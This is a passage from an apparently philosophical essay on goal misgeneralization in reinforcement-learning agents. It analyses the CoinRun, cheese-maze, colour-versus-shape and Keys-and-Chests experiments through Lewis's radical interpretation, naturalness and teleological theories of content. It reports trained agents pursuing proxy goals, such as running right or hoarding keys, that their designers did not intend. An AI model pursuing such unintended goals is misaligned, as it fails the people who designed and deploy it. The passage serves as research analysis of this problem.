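If fit takes strict precedence over eligibility, however, a goal with a special clause for every slip the agent ever made would be selected over any plain goal, because it would fit the agent's behaviour better. Elliott can answer that fit requires only near-enough rationality, so a plain goal together with some ordinary mistakes fits well enough to count as tied. But deciding how many mistakes are ordinary already involves trading fit against simplicity. Lewis himself allowed for "give and take" between eligibility and other factors.

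Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use numbers instead of rankings. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, points out that if each property has a numerical degree of naturalness, an interpreter can add up the degrees without producing a cyclic ranking. This works only if such numbers exist, and the interpreter would still need to know how much naturalness makes up for a given loss of fit.

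*Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021) raises a separate objection to the use of decision theory. It argues that every existing theorem for deriving an agent's beliefs and desires from its preferences leaves the beliefs underdetermined, imposes conditions that no ordinary agent meets, or relies on information that the physical facts would not give an interpreter. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis cited in 1974, preferences fix only the product of probability and utility. If one agent is 40% confident of something worth 3 and another is 60% confident of something worth 2, the product is 1.2 for both. Elliott answers that Lewis never meant preferences alone to determine the interpretation, since evidence and the reasonableness of beliefs also constrain it.

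### Four meanings of "more natural"

Neither "coin" nor "right-hand end" is gerrymandered, but eligibility might still favour one of them. Williams discusses a precedent from physics. Before the twentieth century, what physicists said about "mass" fitted both rest mass and a quantity that also includes energy of motion. The philosopher Hartry Field concluded that the word's reference had been indeterminate. Williams points out that we now tend to interpret Newton as having talked about rest mass, the quantity that interests physicists more. Perhaps one goal could have a similar advantage over another, but that depends on what "more natural" means.

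In Lewis's sense, a goal is more natural if it involves more natural properties, and he thought fundamental physics was the best guide to which properties those are. This seems to favour the right-hand end, since physics describes positions and directions but not coins. But Lewis also thought that some things are more eligible than others. He compared a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce, unlike the chunk, has an edge where density and chemical composition change abruptly. Many chains of cause and effect also run through him. The coin is more like Bruce, because it has a clear outline and touching it ends the level and earns the reward. The end of the level has a wall, but arriving there has no effect of its own. The cheese has the same advantage over the corner, which is just another square of the maze. Lewis's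 standard therefore doesn't clearly favour either goal in either comparison.

Weatherson thinks a theory of content needs a different kind of naturalness, the kind that makes it reasonable to project a property onto new cases. People reasonably project colours even though colours matter little to fundamental physics. Being an electron is highly natural, but it is hard to project for anyone who doesn't already know it is natural. A learner with no other information would have equally good grounds for "reward comes from the coin" and "reward comes from the end", because both held in all 100,000 training levels and neither makes a special exception for new ones. Weatherson's standard therefore also leaves coin and end tied, and the same reasoning applies to cheese and corner when the cheese was always in the corner.

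A second meaning is that the goal has a shorter description. Williams interprets Lewis as measuring a property's naturalness by its shortest definition in a language whose basic predicates stand only for perfectly natural properties. No one knows how to define a shoe in terms of microphysics, and a coin in a video game would be no easier. Descriptions can be compared in other languages, but which goal has the shorter one depends on the language. In English, "the coin" is shorter than "the right-hand end of the level". In a language of button presses, "hold right" is very short, while reaching the coin takes different instructions depending on whether it is to the left or the right. A language could even have a single word for the gerrymandered goal. Williams explains that Lewis recognized this problem, since a specially invented predicate can reduce an entire physical theory to one short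 sentence.

Which goal seems simpler also depends on which goals are compared. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, calls "go to the end of the level" simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The second goal includes the first, so it has to be more complex. But the designers rewarded the agent only for picking up the coin, and the goal "pick up the coin" has no extra clause.

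The forum post is mainly about a third meaning of "natural", that the goal is easier for the network and training method to learn. Its guess is that a simpler goal fixes fewer of the network's weights, so more settings of the weights meet it. With three weights, a goal that fixes one leaves a plane of suitable networks, and a goal that fixes two leaves only a line. If each fixed weight can vary within one hundredth of its range, a random network has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting the first goal and a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting the second. The post reports no experiment that tests this. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more, since a rule that earns reward early could become established before competing rules.

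Whatever the mechanism, the CoinRun results suggest that going right was easier to learn than going for the coin, because agents trained with several random seeds went right. Likewise, the mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner went to the corner. Other networks or training methods might lead to different tendencies.

Finally, a goal may be more natural because it is easier for human observers to think of. People who know video games will probably think of the coin first, and the game is named after it. People who see a mouse and some cheese will think of the cheese. Goodman proposed a similar solution to the grue problem. He said that "green" is more entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in many more past predictions. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, objects that facts about which predicates are entrenched are no more accessible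 than facts about which classes matter to nature.

Williams considers a version of this approach that measures eligibility by length of description in English, and lists problems with it. If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", "vert" should mean the bluer range, but this standard would pull its meaning towards green. Creatures in a very different environment could also think about things for which English has no word. A trained network might likewise respond to a visual feature that no person has named. Lewis rejects any account on which properties count as natural because people take an interest in them.

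The table compares the verdicts.

| Meaning of "more natural" | Coin or right-hand end | Cheese or top right corner |
|---|---|---|
| Involves more natural properties | No clear winner | No clear winner |
| Has a shorter description | Coin in English, end in a language of button presses | Cheese in English, unclear in a language of moves |
| Easier for these networks to learn | End, or simply moving right | Corner, if training seldom puts the cheese elsewhere |
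| Easier for people to think of | Coin | Cheese |

The last two rows conflict for both pairs, which may be why the experiments surprise people. An observer who expects the agent to learn the obvious goal is assuming that what seems obvious to a person is also easiest for the network to learn.

### Whether the learned goal needed simpler actions

jbkjr and Langosco proposed that training favoured the end of the level because that goal is simple in terms of actions. The agent has only to move as far right as possible. They said the same about the mouse that learned to go to the top right corner.

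In CoinRun, going right is plausibly the more natural goal. In the seven-cell corridor, "always step right" reaches the right end from any cell, while an agent that reaches the coin wherever it lies must also step left when the coin is to its left. If training never puts the coin there, nothing rewards the agent for learning to step left. The real game adds enemies and obstacles, but an agent has to deal with them whichever goal it pursues.

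The maze is different. A commenter on the post replied that navigating to a corner seems much more complex than always moving right. But as the commenter acknowledged, navigating to the corner should be compared with navigating to cheese. To reach either, the mouse must find its way between the walls, and it may have to start by going left or down. The corner may still be easier because the mouse need not pick out a piece of cheese in the image. That would make perception simpler but not the actions, and the difference would be small if most of what the network has to learn is how to find paths.

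The commenter wondered whether a smaller difference in complexity would require fewer corrective examples, and noticed that CoinRun seemed to be a counterexample. The difference there was potentially large, yet moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough, compared with moving the cheese in about 10% of levels in the cheese-in-the-corner maze. The experiments used different networks and amounts of training, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that simplicity of action explains both cases.

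Even if correct, an explanation of this kind is about the policy, whereas a goal's eligibility depends on its content. "Get the coin" is a simple goal that may require a complicated policy. The forum post on simple goals makes the same distinction in a footnote, and says only that simple goals can generally be expected to allow simple policies. Simple actions might therefore explain why training produced an agent that goes right, but that would not make "the right-hand end" a more eligible goal.

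### The premise of equal eligibility

The argument that some indeterminacy remains has three premises:

- Equal fit: the two goals fit the agent's dispositions equally well.
- Equal eligibility: neither goal is a more eligible content than the other.
- Nothing else: no other fact, such as the agent's training history or inner workings, makes one ascription true.

If all three premises are true, there is no fact about which goal the agent has. Lewis would probably have disputed the last one, because he took a tie between two perfect interpretations as a sign that a constraint was missing.

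In CoinRun, "coin" and "right-hand end" fit the training runs equally well, but "right-hand end" fits the agent's dispositions better. The argument's premise of equal fit is therefore false, whichever goal is more eligible. "The wall" and "the coin in levels seen so far, otherwise the wall" fit the agent's dispositions equally well, but they aren't equally eligible, as the argument also assumes. The argument requires two goals that fit an agent's dispositions equally well, neither of which is gerrymandered.

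Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese in half of all mazes and to the corner in the other half, with no simple pattern. "Cheese" and "corner" would then fit its behavior equally badly, which leaves open whether they would also be equally eligible.

It is doubtful that "cheese" and "corner" are exactly equal in naturalness. If they were, "cheese" would be more eligible than a slightly less natural version of the corner goal, such as "the top right corner or the square below it". It is hard to be confident that it is, because the two goals compare so differently by different standards. They are probably too unlike for a precise comparison, a possibility Williams allows for when he notes that naturalness may give only a partial ordering. The argument still holds, because it requires only that neither goal be more eligible.

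Someone who rejects the premise that the two goals are equally eligible must show that one has an advantage of the right kind. The advantage cannot be that people think of it sooner, because then two research teams with different habits could ascribe different goals to the same mouse and both be right. A shorter description could count only if there were some reason to prefer one language to the others. Lewis's natural properties would supply such a reason, and perhaps the full physical definition of "cheese" in this game is a little shorter than that of "corner". The tie would then be underdetermination, since there would be a fact about which goal the mouse has that nobody could work out. But such a definition would have to describe the computer that runs the game, and its length seems irrelevant to what the mouse wants. The disjunction in "quus" is different because it concerns what the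 person would be trying to do. So the premise is credible for goals like these, unless ease of learning can break the tie.

### Ease of learning as a reason and as a cause

Ease of learning best matches what these networks did, and it gives an investigator a good reason to expect one goal rather than another. If training usually produces agents that run to the end, the next agent will probably do so too. This knowledge belongs in the prior when calculating the odds between two goals. But a reason to believe an ascription need not be part of what makes it true. A child's birth in Lyon is a reason to think that she speaks French and helps explain why she does, but her ability to speak and understand the language is what makes the claim true.

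On Elliott's account, Lewis interprets an inner state by the part it typically plays in agents of a certain kind, so an unusual individual can have a desire that its own behaviour would not suggest. Ease of learning could therefore affect how we interpret an atypical network, because it influences what networks of that design usually learn. But the typical networks have to be interpreted first, and if two goals fit all of them equally well, the tie remains.

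A further difficulty is that training produces networks, each with a single policy. "The wall" and "the coin in levels seen so far, otherwise the wall" call for the same actions in every level, so any policy that pursues one also pursues the other, and neither can be easier to learn as a policy. When two goals call for different actions, training may well favour one of them, but then the resulting agent's dispositions will usually fit that goal better too, and the interpreter can rely on fit.

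Two networks could follow the same policy through different internal steps, with one checking whether a level is familiar and the other not. This difference in steps could give an interpreter grounds for ascribing different goals to the two networks. One set of steps might also be easier to learn, but that would explain only how a network came to use them.

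## Colour against shape, and retraining with new random seeds

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, the agent had to choose between an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which it couldn't rely on place. They trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, then tested it in mazes that instead had a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random. The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only way to the gem led through the red line).

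Neither position nor reward favours one object over the other. In CoinRun, the coin was still present in the test, so running past it was a failure by the designers' standard, but here the rewarded object is gone. The mouse would have made the same moves in every training maze whether it was seeking yellow things, lines or yellow lines, and it had never earned or missed a reward for reaching a red line or a yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the mouse to collect lines. The same runs would count as successes if the designers wanted it to collect yellow things.

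### Objects too small to see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game draws each frame at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives it shrunk to 64 by 64. In the largest mazes, each square is then only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth. When the objects were visible, they were one to four coloured pixels.

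A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and a mouse with no preference goes to whichever one it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. Only the gem is visible in $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ of mazes, and only the line in $0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$. The mouse then reaches the gem in

$$0.40 + \tfrac12 \times 0.50 = 65\%$$

of mazes without caring about colour at all. A mouse that always took a visible gem would score 85%. The observed 89% is much closer to the second figure, so the preference was probably real. But a shape made of one to four pixels is hardly a shape, and the experiment says little about what a mouse would do if it could see both objects properly.

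### A hundred retrained mice

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible when the image was shrunk. Training took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it more than 1,000 times. Between runs they changed only the random seed, which also determined the levels each mouse trained on.

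Each mouse was tested on 1,000 new levels. A trained mouse took about 4 steps to reach an object, while one moving at random took 96, so the length of a run showed whether a mouse had kept its skill. A mouse heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% counted as a full preference.

The first hundred mice were trained on a yellow line against a textured background. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several chose each about equally often and were just as skilful. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same mice preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A person would describe both tests as a choice between the right shape and the right colour, so it is odd that many of the mice's preferences depended on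 whether the line was red or green.

The explanation they propose is that the mouse receives colour as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the first two. On a plain black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Bright line | Bright line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Bright gem | Bright gem | Nothing |
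| Red line | Bright line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Bright line | Nothing |

Training rewards a mouse equally whether it finds the yellow line through the red channel or the green one. Suppose a mouse uses only the green channel. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it can't see the line, so it goes for the gem, and an observer concludes that it cares about colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it sees a line exactly like the one in training next to an unfamiliar shape. If it goes for the line, the observer concludes that it cares about shape. A mouse that uses only the red channel would give the opposite impression in each test.

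### Evidence for and against the channel explanation

The game's textures are not equally bright in all three colour channels, which might have made it easier for one line than the other to draw mice away from the gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another hundred mice on black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the mice split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

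If the explanation is right, mice that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the hundred mice supported this, with the first preference accounting for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$). The researchers had expected a closer fit. Measurement error explains little of the shortfall, because with 1,000 levels per mouse, chance moves a preference by at most about 1.6 percentage points. One mouse preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem. It can't have relied on the green channel alone, because that channel doesn't show the red line. The researchers suggest that it had learned both the shape and the colour.

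Another experiment is stronger evidence against the simple form of the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a hundred more mice on a red line against black, so that the line was visible in only one colour channel. They expected these mice to prefer the same object, but when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers say they can't explain this.

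Mice trained this way chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, more often than they would have if they had ignored the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the mice were avoiding green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook the lines for walls. If so, some of the mice may have avoided the yellow line too, since it is bright in the green channel. Testing the same mice on lines with varying amounts of green would show whether this is right.

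### One mouse in 512

To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 mice to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels, and gave each mouse 11 choices between two objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another did worse than a random mouse when both lines were visible in only one channel. Two mice had no preference between the white line and a yellow line, as if they ignored the blue channel.

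A search through so many mice and measurements is bound to turn up some oddities. One mouse seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but so slightly that the researchers attributed it to chance. The preference of the mouse that liked white gems is harder to explain as chance, because it was strong over 1,000 levels.

Langosco and colleagues reported consistent results across several seeds, but there could still be rare exceptions. If one seed in 500 produces a particular preference, a team that trains five agents has only about a 1% chance of seeing it.

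### Crosses, diamonds and a second round of training

Brown and Young varied the task and used a single seed for each agent, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied the seed and mostly kept the task the same. Brown and Young's goal objects were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings, in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each of these 12 objects, then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which made 108 agents in all. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, for 24 objects and 276 pairs.

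A single ranking predicted 89.73% of held-out preferences, averaged over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object in the maze. This figure excludes near-ties, where the agent's choices between the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points. Training had not required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never seen together.

Shape generally influenced these rankings more than colour did, though not for every object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds. Brown and Young fitted a model that gives each feature a strength, representing how readily agents come to value it. The strengths were 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus sign, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for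 black. The walls were also black, which gave agents a reason not to approach black things. Including black therefore makes colour look weaker on average.

Goals from the first round of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, though neither feature was rewarded in the second round. The order of training also mattered when the two objects shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

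Brown and Young's model explains this result. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features, faster for stronger features, until the goal's total reaches a fixed level. Say that level is 12, and that crosses, red and diamonds gain value at relative speeds of 6, 3 and 1. (These figures are illustrative and ignore the model's interactions between features.)

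| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 10 | 2 | 3 |

When the second round begins, the red cross is already worth 9 because it is red, so training adds only 3, of which 2 go to the cross shape. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, which learn little about a new signal when an old one already predicts the food. The agents in the first and last rows both value the red cross at 12 and would pursue it equally well, but if offered a blue cross and a red ring, the first would choose the cross and the last the ring.

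### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young say that their finding on shape agrees with two earlier studies of image-processing networks. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues found that networks trained to name the objects in photographs matched new objects by shape more often than by colour. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), Feinman and Lake found the same preference after training networks on as few as six examples of each of eight categories defined by shape. When they defined categories by colour instead, the networks came to prefer colour, and needed less data to do so. Before any training, their image network had chosen the shape match 38% of the time and the colour match 42%. These studies show that networks can learn to favour shape when success depends on it, whereas Brown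 and Young's agents could have succeeded by using either feature.

In studies where colour and shape predicted the label equally well during training, networks favoured colour. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network on images whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images in which these features disagreed. All three kinds classified the images by colour nearly every time, and the order of preference among the features was stable across ten seeds. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that networks trained on images whose colour and shape both predicted the label represented colour better than shape. Colour was also easier than shape to decode from the same networks before training, so the preference may begin with how the untrained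 network processes images.

The design of the network doesn't obviously explain the difference either. Langosco and colleagues used a residual network, in which some connections skip layers, while Brown and Young used a plain one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that residual networks represent shape especially strongly, even though they learn colour sooner. If that carried over to choices in a maze, the residual network should have been the one to go for the line.

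The pictures are a more likely cause. Brown and Young drew every object 16 pixels wide, while the line and the gem in the original maze were sometimes only a pixel or two wide. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) concludes that a network's bias towards shape depends heavily on the task and the details of the images.

The channels might also matter. If the floor of Brown and Young's mazes is white, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as dark crosses in the green channel. A mouse that relied on that channel couldn't tell them apart, so its behaviour would look like a preference for shape. On a black floor, pure red and pure blue objects have no channel in common, so relying on one channel would look like a preference for colour. Repeating their experiment with a black floor and differently coloured walls would test this.

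### The same training, different goals

Several results suggest that an agent's behaviour in training does not determine its goal. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed only in their random seeds and reached almost identical accuracy. The proportion of objects they matched by shape still varied (mean 0.63, standard deviation 0.05) and did not correlate significantly with accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found similar variation between seeds in every application it examined.

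These agents may not have behaved in exactly the same way in training. Agents with equal accuracy or equally short runs can still differ in small ways, and each of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mice saw its own set of levels. On textured backgrounds, a mouse that used the green channel might have had more trouble spotting the line on some floors than a mouse that used the red one, and a detailed record would show this. But on a black background, the yellow line is equally bright in both channels in every maze, so even a perfect record of successful runs might not be enough to tell which channel the mouse was using.

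The variation across seeds shows that the training record underdetermines a network's goal, but it doesn't support indeterminacy. Mice trained with different seeds are different networks, and the ones that chose differently in the tests were already disposed to do so when training ended. Because of this variation, we can't speak of a single goal that a training set-up teaches. An interpreter has to ascribe goals to individual networks, and can use the frequency of each preference across seeds only as a prior.

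### Categories that nobody proposed

Several of the first hundred mice chose the red line and the yellow gem about equally often without losing any skill. This could mean that "the line" and "the yellow thing" describe their goal equally well even off-distribution. It could also mean that they went to whatever was bright in the red channel, regardless of shape, since both objects are bright there. In that case, the two goals would seem tied only because the observers considered too few goals. A test with a green line and a yellow gem could check this, because a mouse that follows the red channel should choose the gem.

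The same thing can happen with photographs. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on faces for which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks labelled new faces of this kind perfectly, but none of the three features was enough to explain their success, so they were probably also using something that nobody had labelled. Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, and that the agents' choice between these goals was "often inexplicable".

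Ritter and colleagues introduce the problem of learning words with Quine's example of a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "animal" or "undetached parts of rabbits". Developmental psychologists responded by looking for biases that lead children to the usual meaning, such as assuming that a word names a whole object. An adult guessing what a child means can rely on the child having similar biases, but a researcher can't assume this of a network. A person sees yellow as a single colour, for example, but the mouse receives it as brightness in two separate grids.

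A mouse might want yellow lines and use brightness in the green channel only to recognize them. Similarly, a traveller who wants her own suitcase may look for a red ribbon on the luggage belt, but she will put a stranger's case back once she reads the name tag. A mouse that wanted yellow lines should choose a yellow line over a green one when it can see both, because the two differ in the red channel. If a mouse never uses that difference to correct its choice, an interpreter has little reason to say that it wants yellow lines in particular.

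The two mice that had no preference between white and yellow lines are a harder case. One can say that they want lines that are bright in red and green, or that they want white lines and mistake yellow ones for white. If they ignore the blue channel everywhere, both ascriptions predict the same choices in every maze, and neither goal is gerrymandered. The principle of charity counts against ascribing a mistake that the mouse has the evidence to correct, and every image it receives includes the blue channel. But if the network discards that channel in its first layer, it is less clear that the mouse has that evidence.

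## Whether the history of reward settles the goal

If the two mice that ignored the blue channel treat white and yellow lines alike in every maze, their behaviour cannot show whether they want white lines in particular. But every line that earned them a reward was white, and perhaps that makes white lines their goal. Likewise, the designers of CoinRun rewarded the agent only for touching coins, so when it ran past a moved coin, it may have been aiming at coins and failing.

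This proposal draws on teleological theories of content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* (2023) notes that most defenders of these theories also hold that functions depend on history. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce. Hearts also thump, but thumping is not their function because it did not help those ancestors survive or reproduce.

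A function in this sense is a standard that an individual can fail to meet. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. If goals work the same way, an agent can have a goal even if its behaviour fails to serve that goal in every test anyone runs.

### Goals as what training selected

David Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect led past selection to favour it, so a desire that spread because it got people fed is a desire for food. The content of a belief then follows from the desire it works with. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, they believe there is food in the fridge, because that has to be true for the trip to satisfy the desire. The CoinRun agent runs right because running right got it coins, so by this reasoning it wants the coin and believes the coin is on the right, a belief that is false in levels where the coin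 has been moved.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) applies the historical approach to trained networks. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that learning from feedback creates functions, as natural selection does. Training keeps the weights that have the right effects and changes the others. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function, however. A leaking hose may go unmended because its fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but nobody thinks the leak's function is to poison people.

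Butlin says that AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, has the function of classifying images but no goal, much as a heart has a function but no goal. Training compared each of the network's answers with the correct label, and those answers had no effect on which photograph came next. In reinforcement learning, an action changes what the agent observes next, and training gives the action credit for later rewards. The agent therefore takes some actions because actions of that kind brought greater reward over whole episodes during training, and on Butlin's account this is what having a goal amounts to.

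The agent keeps its goal after the researchers freeze its weights, because its history of reward still explains what it does. A second network that learned to copy the agent's every move from labelled examples would have no goal, because its training did not depend on the consequences of its actions. Butlin accepts this result and the view that having a goal depends on an agent's past as well as its present dispositions.

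The CoinRun agent has a goal by these criteria, but the criteria do not determine which one. Butlin ties goals to greater cumulative reward. Only the coin gives reward in CoinRun, which suggests that the goal is the coin, but reaching the end of the level also led to greater reward in every training level. Butlin set out to distinguish systems with goals from systems without them, which does not require choosing between two goals that would have earned the same reward.

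### The frog and the fly

Jerry Fodor raised the standard objection with the example of a frog that flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose that where frogs evolved, flies were the only small, dark, moving things. Then every frog that snapped at flies also snapped at small, dark, moving things, and got the same number of meals under either description. Fodor concluded that selection cannot make the frog's inner state about one and not the other. The philosopher Bergman observes that an airgun pellet might well set off the same state, though no one is tempted to say that the state is about pellets. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

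The same is true of "coin" and "coin at the right-hand end". Every coin in training was at the right-hand end, so training that reinforced reaching coins also reinforced reaching coins at the right-hand end. If the agent's goal was only to reach coins at the right-hand end, running past a coin in the middle of a level was consistent with that goal.

Defenders of teleological theories usually reply that selection depends on which effect caused a trait to spread. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they thumped, although the two always went together. In CoinRun, the program gives a reward of 10 when the character touches the coin, wherever the coin is, so the coin's position at the right-hand end did nothing to produce the reward. On this reply, training selected for reaching coins, and their position only accompanied the reward, as thumping accompanies pumping.

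The reply works less well against "the right-hand end" itself. Karen Neander pointed out that selection often favours a whole chain of effects. A gene in an antelope might alter its haemoglobin, which takes up more oxygen, which lets the animal climb to richer pasture, which keeps it healthier. Each link helped the gene to spread. In CoinRun, the agent ran right and arrived at the end, where it touched the coin and earned the reward. Arriving at the end was how the agent got to the coin, so it was a link in the chain rather than a side effect.

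The training rule shows where the links enter. In simplified form, after each action the actor-critic method changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \hat{A}_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the picture on the screen, $a_t$ is the action, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability the network gave that action. The number $\hat{A}_t$ measures how far the outcome exceeded the critic's prediction. The coin influences the update through $\hat{A}_t$, since touching it produces the reward. The picture influences the update through the other factor, which strengthens the connection between the action and the features the network was using. If the network was responding to the ground ahead or the end wall, training tied those features to going right, even though the coin produced the reward.

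### Bacteria, snorf and other replies

Fred Dretske discussed a natural case that closely resembles CoinRun. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters leads down to the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, which is comparable to moving the coin in CoinRun, they swim up to their deaths. Dretske thought a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and he hoped this would be a clear case of error. But the magnets' function might be to indicate oxygen-free conditions or merely to indicate magnetic north, and in the second case the bacteria have made no mistake.

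Dretske's solution was to require that the creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could fully specify what its state was for. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, and the list is then complete. A CoinRun agent stops learning when researchers freeze its weights, which they do before every test. Dretske later dropped the requirement for content in general but kept it for content that explains behaviour, and goal ascriptions are meant to explain behaviour.

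For Ruth Millikan, a state's content depends on the system that uses it. The content is the condition that had to hold for that system to succeed in the way that explains its survival. The frog's feeding system succeeded only when there was food in front of it, so the frog's state means "food". Critics object that much else had to hold, such as the fly carrying no infection and no crow standing nearby. Millikan can exclude some conditions, such as gravity, because they do not vary with the frog's state. The coin's position at the end also did not vary in training, so she could treat it as background and conclude that the agent's goal was the coin.

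Neander asks instead what the system came to respond to. A frog's eye cannot detect nutrition, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had, so she takes the frog's visual state to mean "something small, dark and moving". CoinRun agents did almost as well when the coin was invisible, so on Neander's approach the state that makes them move right represents something in the image other than the coin. But she offers the theory for perception, so it bears more on what the agent sees than on its goals.

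None of these philosophers was writing about CoinRun. The last column of the table extends their answers by analogy.

| Philosopher | What determines the content | Frog | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The condition that had to hold for success | Food | The coin |
| Neander | The features the system came to respond to | Something small, dark and moving | Whatever in the picture sends it right |
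| Nicholas Agar | All the properties that contributed to selection | Small, dark, moving food | The coin at the right-hand end |
| Papineau | No single answer in creatures without separate beliefs and desires | Indeterminate | Indeterminate, unless it has separate beliefs and desires |

Papineau's entry also limits his theory of desire. On this theory, the coin is the CoinRun agent's goal only if the agent has distinct desires and beliefs, and a network that turns images directly into moves may have neither.

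Paul Pietroski tests Millikan's answer with a story about the kimu, colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets some of them detect red and enjoy seeing it. Each morning these kimu climb a hill to see something red, and so they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps kimu away from snorf. Millikan's theory therefore implies that the state red produces in the kimu means something like "fewer snorf this way", and she accepts this. Pietroski replies that if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk to it. They may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one.

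The flag serves the same purpose as a distinguishing level. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But a liking for red explains both the climb and the walk to the flag, while a wish to avoid snorf explains the walk only with the help of a false belief. Explaining the CoinRun agent's behavior by a desire for the coin also requires a false belief. Under *radical interpretation* in Lewis's style, that belief might be excusable, since the agent's training supported it, but the history of selection alone gives no reason to prefer the explanation that needs one.

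Philosophers have proposed many other answers to the frog problem. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of them is convincing, and offers its own.

### Keys that never paid

In CoinRun, a historical theory at least has an obvious candidate for the agent's goal, because the coin was the only source of reward. In some other experiments, agents learned to pursue things that had never produced any reward.

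Langosco and colleagues built a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it and opens a chest by touching it while holding a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. With $K$ keys and $C$ chests, the agent can open at most

$$\min(K, C)$$

chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth one more chest. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

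In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues call this behavior routine but do not count how often it happened. The average reward was much lower in test mazes than in training. The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned it because keys gave more frequent signs of progress than chests did.

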